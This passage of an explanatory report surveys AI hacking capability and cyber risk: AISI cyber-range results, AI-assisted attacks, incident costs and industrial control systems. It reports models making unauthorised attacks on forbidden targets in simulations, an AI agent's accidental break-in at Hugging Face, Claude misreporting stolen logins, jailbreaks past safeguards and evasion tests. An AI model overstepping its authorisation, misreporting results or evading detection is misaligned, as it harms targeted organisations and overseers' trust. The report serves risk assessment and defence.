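Nearly all of these scores come from evaluations with reduced safeguards. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's normal filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit, and in 88.2% of cases the filters blocked it before it took any action. But people can sometimes trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of such tricks, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

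### Crossing a whole network

A single exploit rarely gets an attacker everything they want, so AISI tests whether agents can plan an attack and carry it through many steps. It builds simulated networks, called *cyber ranges*, for these tests.

The best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers. Completing the attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range and one other, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The models got further when they had more computing power. Each time it was multiplied by the same factor, they made roughly the same amount of extra progress, with no sign of levelling off.

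No model finished The Last Ones until Mythos Preview did in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Both ranges were easier than a real company's network because the agent started with access and nobody was defending them.

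AISI also measures progress by how long a human expert would take to do the hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the figure was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. In a year, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 at the slower rate and about 94 at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, but it is unclear by how much because AISI's tasks were not long enough. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks, which take an expert between eight and twelve hours, on every attempt.

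AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from an American security company and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It represents a fictional company doing confidential research, with many of the protections a careful company would use. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost a twelfth run to an unrelated technical fault.

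The attacks were also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Given only the objective, the agents reached it by forming hypotheses about the network's defences, running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

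The agents succeeded in all 23 completed runs, which can't be luck, but the conditions helped. A configuration mistake let them reach internal services that they should have had to break in to reach, so the runs are weaker evidence about breaking in from outside than about moving around once inside. AISI had turned off a built-in Windows protection for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, which left the agents fewer ways in but also less to search through. AISI still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget or better tools might have improved it.

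The most important omission is that Zero Energy had automatic protection software but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and respond. If an agent spends 15 hours experimenting on a company's servers, a security team has that long to notice it. On Irregular's separate tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though Astra was clearly better at almost everything else. AI may therefore be improving more slowly at hiding than at breaking in, although this is a small set of tests by one company.

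These scores don't measure how often a model would attack something without permission, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks with tempting forbidden targets nearby. Astra never went after those targets, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated hacking tests.

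### Attacks directed by people

People have already used AI agents for serious attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in for only a handful of important decisions in each attack.

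Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic said the group got into a small number of its targets but did not give an exact count. Claude also sometimes reported obtaining login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

A year later, such attacks no longer required a state's support. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, across several sectors. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but it did not give them abilities beyond those of a typical attacker.

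This is quite different from what the best models do in tests. Criminals have little reason to pay for original research into a well-defended network when so many organisations have left old vulnerabilities unfixed.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers and defenders can both use a model that finds thousands of flaws. Which side benefits more depends on who finds each flaw first and how long it then goes unfixed.

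The second of these currently favours attackers. Within a few months, Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in open-source projects faster than some maintainers could deal with them, and each took two weeks to patch on average. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the patch. Some never will, because they rely on equipment that they cannot take out of service or whose maker has stopped issuing patches. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to longstanding weaknesses that AI can now uncover.

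Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that defenders also cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its network has to worry that the agent will break something, while a criminal attacking the hospital does not. Safeguards in AI models can add to the defenders' disadvantage. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July break-in with commercial models, their filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker (Willison 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, instead.

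Defenders' main advantage is that they can use the strongest models before most attackers can. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations in June. How long this head start lasts depends largely on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, and whose safeguards can be removed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best of them match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

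Unauthorized people can also get access to restricted models. A small group of outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, using the login of someone who worked for a contractor. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for hacking.

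Defenders seem to be using their head start. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in early November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Companies can fix their own code much faster than volunteers can fix open-source projects. Anthropic's customers, for example, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A single patch also protects everyone who installs it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which advises the Australian government on security, thinks AI agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders.

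Horne still expects attacks to increase, and warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. When he made this forecast, experts had not seen attackers exploit flaws at a rate that matched the surge in newly discovered flaws. The NCSC's report three weeks later doesn't contradict what the experts saw, since attacks that use AI can become more common without the total number of attacks rising as fast.

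Anthropic expects defenders to have the advantage eventually, because developers will be able to find most flaws before they release their software, but it considers the period before then dangerous. Its expectation seems right for large software companies, which have early access and can patch quickly, but is less reassuring for a small clinic with ten-year-old equipment. The attacks the NCSC described in November used old weaknesses, so finding new ones faster would not have helped the victims.

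### Models the public cannot use

Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so AI may already be able to do more than public models can. In July, OpenAI described the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, then its best public model for hacking. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that, after testing the unreleased model Astra, the company could not rule out that it had critical hacking ability. OpenAI released Astra in September. It had paused a large training run for future versions after the Hugging Face attack, but restarted it before the release.

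A model can improve without getting a new name. The version of Mythos Preview that finished both of AISI's older ranges was later than the one AISI first tested, and outsiders would have had no reason to know that the model had changed.

Even after a model is released, most customers cannot use all of its abilities. The public version of Astra refuses to write exploits, and OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI made a similar arrangement for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, with a more permissive version for approved security workers, according to Thesis9. A public model's score in a test without safeguards is therefore closer to what its developer's staff and agents can do with it than to what customers can do.

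These examples suggest that the strongest internal models are at least weeks, and sometimes months, ahead of public ones, but they don't show how large the difference in ability is.

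## Damage to data, services and businesses

An AI that got into a company's network could do a lot of damage without affecting anything physical. It could steal money, or copy, lock, delete or change the company's data. No AI acting on its own is known to have caused a disaster of this kind, so the best guide to the potential damage is the cost of past attacks and accidents. Four are especially well documented: NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017; the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes payments for American hospitals and pharmacies; a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike the same year; and the 2025 attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR).

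| Event | Cause | Size | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Program released by Russian military intelligence | Companies worldwide, infected through Ukrainian tax software | $1.8 billion for eight large companies and $7.3 billion for their customers |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Criminals with a stolen login | Data on 192.7 million people, and payments across American healthcare | $3.09 billion for the company's owner in 2024 |
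| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Accident | 8.5 million Windows machines | $5.4 billion for the largest American companies |
| JLR, 2025 | Attack that halted car production | More than 5,000 organisations | £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) for the UK |

The costs are only roughly comparable. The Change Healthcare figure, for example, leaves out everything the hospitals lost.

### Stolen and locked data

*Ransomware* is a program that scrambles a victim's files so nobody can read them without a key, which the attackers offer to sell. Attackers often copy the files first so they can also threaten to publish them.

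*Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024) describes how criminals both copied data from Change Healthcare and locked its systems. Witty was testifying to the US Senate as chief executive of UnitedHealth Group, which owns the company. On 12 February 2024 the criminals used a stolen login to get into a service for remote workers that did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. They moved through the network and copied data, then locked the systems nine days after getting in. Change Healthcare did not know how they had got in, so it disconnected its data centres, which stopped the attack from spreading but caused a lot more disruption.

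UnitedHealth paid the ransom. IBM's *Change Healthcare attack expected to exceed USD 1 billion in costs* gives an unverified figure of $22 million, which would be less than 1% of what the attack cost UnitedHealth that year. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*, the company spent $2.2 billion on its response and lost another $867 million to business disruption. It also lent about $9 billion to healthcare providers, many of which could not get paid while the systems were down.

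Some services came back much faster than others. By 7 March, 99% of the pharmacies that used Change Healthcare could process claims again, but at the start of May its payment processing was still at 86% of the normal level. According to HHS, the US health department, the company eventually reported that the data theft had affected 192.7 million people, more than half the country's population.

Stolen data usually costs businesses much less than disruption does. *Jaguar Land Rover attack most economically damaging cyber event to hit UK* (Wells, 2025) reports an analysis by the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that estimates the cost of major attacks. The analysis found that disruption accounted for virtually all of the attack's £1.9 billion cost, which was far more than any known data breach had cost. But estimates like this mostly count what organisations lose. Infosecurity Magazine's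 *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* mentions costs such as interrupted business and rebuilt computer systems. A patient whose medical history becomes public may suffer serious harm that these estimates leave out.

### Deleted and altered data

NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its makers had no way to track the decryption keys. Paying the ransom was therefore useless, and the program in effect deleted its victims' files. Russian military intelligence built it to paralyse Ukraine's banks, companies and government, according to *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020). It spread through accounting software that Ukrainian businesses used to report taxes, and reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries.

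Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw that helped NotPetya spread, but the program could collect passwords from an unpatched machine and use them to get into patched ones. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which took ten days. The drug company Merck could not fill some vaccine orders and lost about $670 million, the largest loss among the eight large companies that Crosignani and colleagues studied.

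Altered records can be harder to fix than deleted ones. When files disappear, staff notice at once, and last night's backup restores most of them. But suppose an intruder makes small changes to a company's accounts for three months before anyone notices. Every backup from those months contains some of the false entries, and restoring an older one erases three months of real work. Someone has to go through the entries and decide which to trust. None of the four disasters involved this kind of tampering, so their costs are a poor guide to what it would cost.

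### Stolen money and false news

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. It was the largest known cryptocurrency theft at the time, and the FBI attributed it to North Korea. The thieves had tampered with another company's software, which Bybit's staff used to approve transfers. The theft looked like a routine transfer on the staff's screens, so they approved it.

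A bank can delay a suspicious payment and sometimes reverse it, but no institution can reverse a confirmed transfer on the main cryptocurrency networks. Cryptocurrency is also easier for an AI to hold than money in a bank, because holding it requires only a secret key and no proof of identity. Bybit covered its customers' losses, partly by borrowing, and stayed in business.

False information can move far more money than a theft, but usually not for long. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. American shares lost about $136 billion in value within minutes, several times the combined cost of the four disasters in the table, then recovered almost as quickly once people learned that the report was false. Those who sold at the bottom lost money to the buyers. A false report that took days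 to disprove could do more lasting harm, because companies and banks would have time to act on it.

### Why one failure hits thousands of organisations

CrowdStrike makes software that monitors its customers' computers for intruders. The software receives frequent updates over the internet so that it can recognise new kinds of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The program that should have caught the fault had a bug, and Windows machines that received the update crashed.

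CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had reached 8.5 million machines, or more than 100,000 a minute. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) says this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, and attributes the broad effects to the kind of organisation that uses CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike's customers include airlines, banks and hospitals.

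New versions of CrowdStrike's main program went to a few users first, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Neither precaution applied to the rapid updates, because delaying them would have left customers open to the newest attacks. The company has since promised to release these updates in stages too. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of the machines were back online ten days after the outage.

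A cyberattack can also harm companies whose own computers still work. When NotPetya stopped Maersk from handling containers, it caused problems for the owners of the goods inside. Crosignani and colleagues compared the profits of companies that bought from eight of NotPetya's victims with those of similar companies that did not. They estimate that these customers lost $7.3 billion, four times the losses the eight victims reported.

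The usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage, $10 billion, is probably too low. Auto Remarketing's *3 suggestions for handling cybercrime from 3 New York Fed economists* repeats this figure. The eight companies and their customers alone account for $9.1 billion, which excludes hospitals, government agencies and every company in Ukraine, the main target.

Crosignani and colleagues also found no significant losses among the victims' suppliers or among the customers of the affected customers. The damage mostly stopped at the victims' direct customers, which gives some reason to doubt that one attack could set off an endless chain of failures.

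The attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) also harmed its suppliers. It halted production for five weeks from 1 September 2025, according to *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025), and a company that makes parts for only one carmaker has no other buyer for them. The Cyber Monitoring Centre counted losses at several levels of JLR's supply chain and among its dealers. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, reported that vehicle manufacturing fell by 28.6% that September, which took 0.17 percentage points off the country's GDP for the month. GDP fell by 0.1%, so it might have grown slightly if vehicle manufacturing had not fallen, although cuts at commercial vehicle plants also contributed to that fall.

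The £1.9 billion estimate may be slightly high. It was based on the assumption that full recovery would take until January 2026, but JLR (2026) says production was back to normal by mid-November, although getting cars to buyers around the world took longer.

### Why some organisations suffer more than others

The CrowdStrike update caused much the same crash everywhere, so it shows how much the damage from an outage depends on the victim. *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), by Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages, estimates the losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. A quarter of them were affected. Affected manufacturers lost about $6 million on average, and affected airlines lost about $143 million. A factory can often make up a few lost hours later in the week, but an airline can't sell seats on flights from a day that has passed.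 Parametrix also found that industries relying on physical computers took longer to recover than those using cloud services.

The damage also depends on how a company arranges its systems and whether its staff can work without them. NotPetya cost the advertising group WPP only about $15 million, partly because its offices' systems were not fully connected to one another. The attack wrecked Maersk's systems, but staff switched to paper and phone calls, and the company still shipped about 80% of its usual volume.

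Companies lose less from an attack on a supplier if they can switch to another. The customers hurt most by NotPetya were those with few alternatives to the supplier that had stopped working. American hospitals had the same trouble in 2024, when Change Healthcare, which processes their claims, was attacked. In an American Hospital Association survey of about 1,000 hospitals, 94% said the attack had hurt them financially and 74% said it had affected patient care (AHA, 2024). In the same survey, 67% found it difficult to switch to another claims processor (Periop Leader, 2024).

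The last big difference is access to cash. Customers affected by NotPetya borrowed more from their banks, which let them keep investing and avoid layoffs. JLR ended its financial year in March 2026 with a £244 million loss, which JLR (2026) attributes partly to American tariffs and a weak Chinese market. But it had £6.9 billion in cash and available credit, including an unused £1.5 billion loan with a government guarantee. A small parts supplier with a month's savings could go bankrupt over a disruption that JLR can absorb. Insurance does not make up for a lack of cash, since Parametrix expected it to cover at most 20% of the large companies' losses from the CrowdStrike failure.

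### When patches cause outages

CrowdStrike's security software caused its own customers to lose service. A series of outages in November 2026 raised the same problem, when AI was finding flaws faster than organisations could comfortably fix them.

A string of technology outages began on 11 November with a failure at Microsoft. More than 450 million users of Microsoft 365 could not send or receive email, according to *What’s Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026). Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase on 16 November. The next day, Apple's app store and an internal network for classified messages at the National Security Agency (NSA)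 both went down.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the main companies involved all said they had found no sign of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. People had suspected a coordinated attack because so many failures happened in one week. Someone broke into an unclassified CIA system that month, but that was a separate incident.

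Several of the outages came from software changes or repairs. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. It did not explain what the fix was for, and said AI had not caused the outage. Apple blamed an internal update.

The link to AI is clearest at the NSA. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, and organisations hurried to install the patches. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems then did "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency mentioned only routine maintenance.

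Organisations that delay a patch to test it give attackers more time to exploit the flaw it fixes. Attackers can find the flaw by studying the patch, and Google reported in November that they were using AI to do this. But installing a patch immediately may break something that depended on the old code. Many companies were already putting off updates for this reason before NotPetya, and some of them were harmed in that attack as a result.

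AI makes the choice harder by increasing the number of patches. As an invented example, if one urgent patch in 200 causes an outage, an organisation that installs 20 a year can expect one outage every ten years, but one that installs 400 can expect two a year. Better security research could therefore cause more outages without any attacker. Old equipment makes the problem worse. Anne Neuberger, a former White House security adviser, told McMillan that the FAA's systems were "known to be ancient".

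### Estimates of an extreme event

Insurers and central banks have tried to estimate the damage from attacks much worse than any so far. They have little data, so their estimates depend heavily on their assumptions.

Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, published one such scenario in 2023 with researchers at Cambridge. In it, a cyberattack on a major payments system disrupts businesses worldwide, and the world economy loses $3.5 trillion over five years. That figure is an average of three versions, weighted by likelihood, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. Even the lowest figure is more than 200 times the usual estimate for NotPetya. Lloyd's and the researchers assumed that damage to payments would spread through the whole economy and last for years, which has never happened after a cyberattack. Lloyd's members sell insurance against such attacks, so they have a commercial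 interest in people taking the risk seriously.

*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2021), a study of the American payments network for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, models an attack that stops one of the five most active banks from sending payments for a day but leaves it able to receive them. Other banks keep paying it as usual, so it accumulates money while they begin to run short. On average, the shortage significantly affects 38% of the rest of the network.

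The damage would be worse if the other banks noticed the problem and held on to their own money. The payments not made that day could then total more than two and a half times the country's daily GDP. Most of them would be late rather than lost, so this total isn't comparable with the cost of NotPetya. But a one-day delay can ruin a company that needs the money to pay a debt that afternoon, and a central bank would have to lend quickly to prevent that.

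The Federal Reserve study seems the better guide, because its assumptions are specific enough to check and it uses records of real payments. It also suggests that an attacker could do very serious damage by disabling one bank that the others depend on, without having to break into thousands of banks.

### What AI would change

None of the four disasters required AI. NotPetya copied itself from machine to machine automatically, and CrowdStrike's update reached millions of computers because they were set up to accept it. To reach as many computers, an AI would have to break into a widely used supplier, as the makers of NotPetya did. Better hacking skills would help it break in, but the number of victims would depend on how many customers the supplier had.

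AI makes more difference to attacks that require separate work on each victim. The criminals who attacked Change Healthcare spent nine days inside a single network. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 for AISI's Zero Energy range. At that price, attempts on 10,000 networks like Change Healthcare's would cost about $1.7 million, less than a tenth of the ransom the company's owner reportedly paid. Many of those attempts would fail against real defenders, but an attacker could recover the cost even if very few succeeded.

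Attacking many organisations at once could also make each attack more harmful, although nobody has measured this. Change Healthcare recovered with help from experts at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and several security firms, and it sent some of its customers to competitors in the meantime. If criminals had also locked the competitors' systems that week, hospitals could not have switched to them, and the experts would have had other victims to help. McMillan reports that companies that help the victims of cyberattacks were already turning away work in November 2026.

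AI changes the loss at a single company much less. A carmaker that can't build cars for five weeks loses the same production whether a person or an AI locked its computers. The loss depends mostly on how long the company takes to rebuild and whether it can keep working in the meantime. AI may speed up some of the repairs, but Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that it is still better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. Some of the work is also physical. Change Healthcare, for example, replaced and handed out thousands of laptops.

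## Reaching physical machinery through a network

An *industrial control system* is a set of computers that runs a physical process, such as a power station, a pipeline or a waterworks. These systems are the most direct way to move heavy machinery over a network. Attackers have used them to cut off electricity and heating, and occasionally to break machines, but such attacks are rarer than attacks on data and payments. An attacker with a network connection must get past several barriers to wreck a machine, and in tests during 2026 AI models got past some of them.

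### How software moves a machine

In a water tower that a pump fills from below, a sensor measures the water level, and a small, rugged computer called a *controller* keeps checking the measurement. The controller starts the pump when the level drops too low and stops it when the tower is full. The same arrangement, with different sensors and motors, opens breakers in an electricity substation or regulates the steam that drives a turbine.

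Operators supervise the controllers from a control room, using screens to read measurements and send commands. Most plants also have separate protective devices. In a substation, a *protection relay* cuts the power when it detects a fault. In a chemical plant, a *safety system* with its own sensors stops the process if the pressure or temperature gets too high. Some protective devices use no computer, such as a spring-loaded valve that lets steam escape when the pressure overcomes the spring.

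Firewalls normally separate the office network, where staff read email and send invoices, from the plant. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) explains that an intruder's final target in an industrial site sits in the lower levels of the network, so an intruder who has got into the office network is still far from it. Even one who reaches a controller may see little more than numbers. A value of 62 could be a water level, a motor speed or a setting that nobody has used for years. To find out what changing it to 90 would do, the intruder would need the plant's drawings or a long time watching the system.

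### What past attacks did

| Attack | Physical effect | Duration | Lasting damage to equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, around 2009–2010 | Centrifuges failed at a uranium enrichment plant | Months | About 1,000 centrifuges |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | Up to six hours | Some control electronics |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv lost power | About an hour | None reported |
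| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | A petrochemical plant made two emergency shutdowns | Two separate stoppages | None reported |
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, 2021 | The owner closed a fuel pipeline | Five days | None |
| Lviv, Ukraine, January 2024 | More than 600 apartment buildings lost heating | Nearly two days | None reported |
| Poland, December 2025 | A turbine stopped at one plant, and 30 wind and solar farms lost remote control | Short outage at the plant | Control electronics |
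| Britain, 2026 | A gas-turbine plant went offline | Four days | Not reported |

Stuxnet, which broke centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, is the clearest case of a program damaging machines on purpose. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. It spread to roughly 100,000 computers elsewhere but did almost no physical harm there, because its makers had written it to act only on equipment arranged like the plant's. Iran replaced the centrifuges and continued to enrich uranium.

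Western governments blame Russian military intelligence for both Ukrainian blackouts. In 2015, crews drove to the substations and turned the power back on by hand. The 2016 attack was more automated. The industrial security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also tried to cause lasting damage but failed.

Triton alarmed engineers more than its effects would suggest because it targeted a safety system. Disabling one does no harm by itself but leaves nothing to stop the plant in an emergency. Here, the interference caused the safety system to shut the plant down, which led investigators to the intruders. In 2022 American prosecutors announced charges against an employee of a Russian government research institute.

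Colonial Pipeline carried nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. Criminals locked some of the company's office computers, and the company shut down the pipeline to keep the infection from reaching its controls. Panic buying then emptied thousands of filling stations. There is no public evidence that the criminals reached the controls, so the case shows that an attacker can stop a plant by making its owner unsure whether it is safe to run.

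The attacks on Polish energy sites took place on 29 December 2025, in freezing weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes how at least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with the companies that run the local grids but kept generating electricity. At a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, security software blocked a program meant to erase the company's data. Suspicious activity at the plant went back to March.

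The intruders interrupted a physical process only at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, a steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped at about 7 a.m. Contractors were doing maintenance, so staff assumed one of them had made a mistake. The staff started repairs at about 7:30, while the intruders were still in the network, and restored the controllers from backups. No customer lost heat or electricity.

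CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) calls the incident the first purely destructive cyberattack on Poland's energy sector. CERT Polska blames a group linked to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attribute the attack with moderate confidence to a different group (The Hacker News, 2026).

The most recent attacks are less well documented. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states in the six months to October 2026, causing flooding and loss of water pressure. The attack on the British gas-turbine plant happened in the same period.

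### Knowing how a plant works

For years, the effort of learning about specialised industrial equipment deterred many hackers. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports that security experts now see AI removing much of this barrier. Much of the necessary knowledge is in manuals, which a model can search far faster than a person can.

Some early evidence comes from *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), which describes an AI agent that ranked in the top ten against teams of human specialists in a 48-hour industrial security competition organised by Dragos. Its tasks included analysing malicious programs and recorded network traffic, which would help an attacker prepare, but taking over a plant requires much more. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower, AISI's undefended simulated industrial network.

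Frenos, a security company, tested how well ten models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that three of the models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered among the most advanced succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The best open-weight model from outside the United States managed 36.2%, and the best American one 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models, so it is hard to say why they differed. The models only had to plan the attacks, and Frenos gave them information about the targets that a real intruder would first have to collect.

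The consulting firm Booz Allen ran a test that came closer to a real attack. It built an imitation factory in Virginia with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, sensors and a robotic arm, and cut it off from the outside world. Pogorelec reports that the models achieved all eight goals Booz Allen set, without engineering documents or guidance on industrial equipment. In the last test, a model took control of the arm and moved it. The rules required the models to get a person's approval before taking any physical action.

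In one run, a model broke through the outer defences and was acting inside the control network just over 16 minutes later. By comparison, the intruders at the smaller Polish plant spent about a week exploring its network. A skilled engineer could have done most of what the models did, but one run combined work that used to take several specialists days.

*Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an existing attack from one model of industrial controller to another. The work took hours and left the controller permanently inoperable. That would be a failure for an intruder who needed the controller to keep working, but it might be enough for one who only wanted to stop the machine attached to it.

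Breaking a large machine usually takes more precise control than stopping it. Stuxnet's makers reportedly practised on real centrifuges before using it. An AI with only network access can't easily do the same, and a simulation may leave out worn bearings, sticking valves or a technician's recent changes. A failed attempt on the real plant may also alert the staff, as happened with Triton. The need for plant-specific knowledge therefore still seems a fairly strong barrier to deliberate destruction, but AI has considerably weakened it as a barrier to switching machines off.

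The same speed is useful to defenders. In the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States used Claude Sonnet 4 to recreate an attack on a simulated water treatment plant so they could test its defences. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that recreating the attack took three hours instead of several weeks. The attack had more than 100 steps, according to PNNL (2026). The researchers had built tools for the model in advance, and when one failed, the model found another way to do the same task.

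People had instructed the models in these tests to attack, so the results are weak evidence about whether an AI would attack a plant unprompted. None of the agents in the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed in 2026 is known to have reached industrial machinery. However, people have tried to use AI to reach it. Pogorelec describes an attack on several Mexican government organisations in which the intruder used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map their networks. The AI identified a management system in the water sector as a possible route to the controls. Dragos, which investigated, found no evidence that the intruder reached the controls.

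### Separate networks

An AI cannot get into a plant by sending data if no cable or radio link connects the plant to the outside. Engineers call this separation an *air gap*. Some sites that need to send readings out, including American nuclear power stations, use a device whose hardware lets data out but not in. Better hacking skills do not help against either arrangement, as long as the site has no overlooked connection.

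Physical machinery often isn't connected to the internet. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz wasn't, but the Stuxnet worm still got in, most likely on a memory stick or a contractor's laptop. An AI with only network access would need a person to carry malware in this way, knowingly or not.

In Poland, the smaller heating plant was not directly connected to the public internet either. The intruders reached it through a wind farm on the same private mobile network, which belonged to the local grid operator. CERT Polska knew of no earlier real attack that used this route. It found that the network settings that allowed it were common in Poland, and it believes they are widespread in other countries. It recommends that plants trust such a network no more than they trust the internet.

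Firewalls between connected networks are a much weaker barrier than a complete air gap. In the Booz Allen test, they slowed the models or helped flag unusual activity, but the models often switched methods or found another route. The agents that took over AISI's Zero Energy range also found paths through it that AISI had not planned. Companies therefore have less and less reason to rely on complicated firewall rules, though they have good reason to rely on a complete air gap.

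Complete separation is expensive, though. A water company that cuts the link to a remote pumping station has to send someone there to change a setting, and the manufacturer can no longer diagnose faults remotely. Most companies accept some connection for these reasons, and they may not know about every connection a contractor has added.

### Protection that software cannot change

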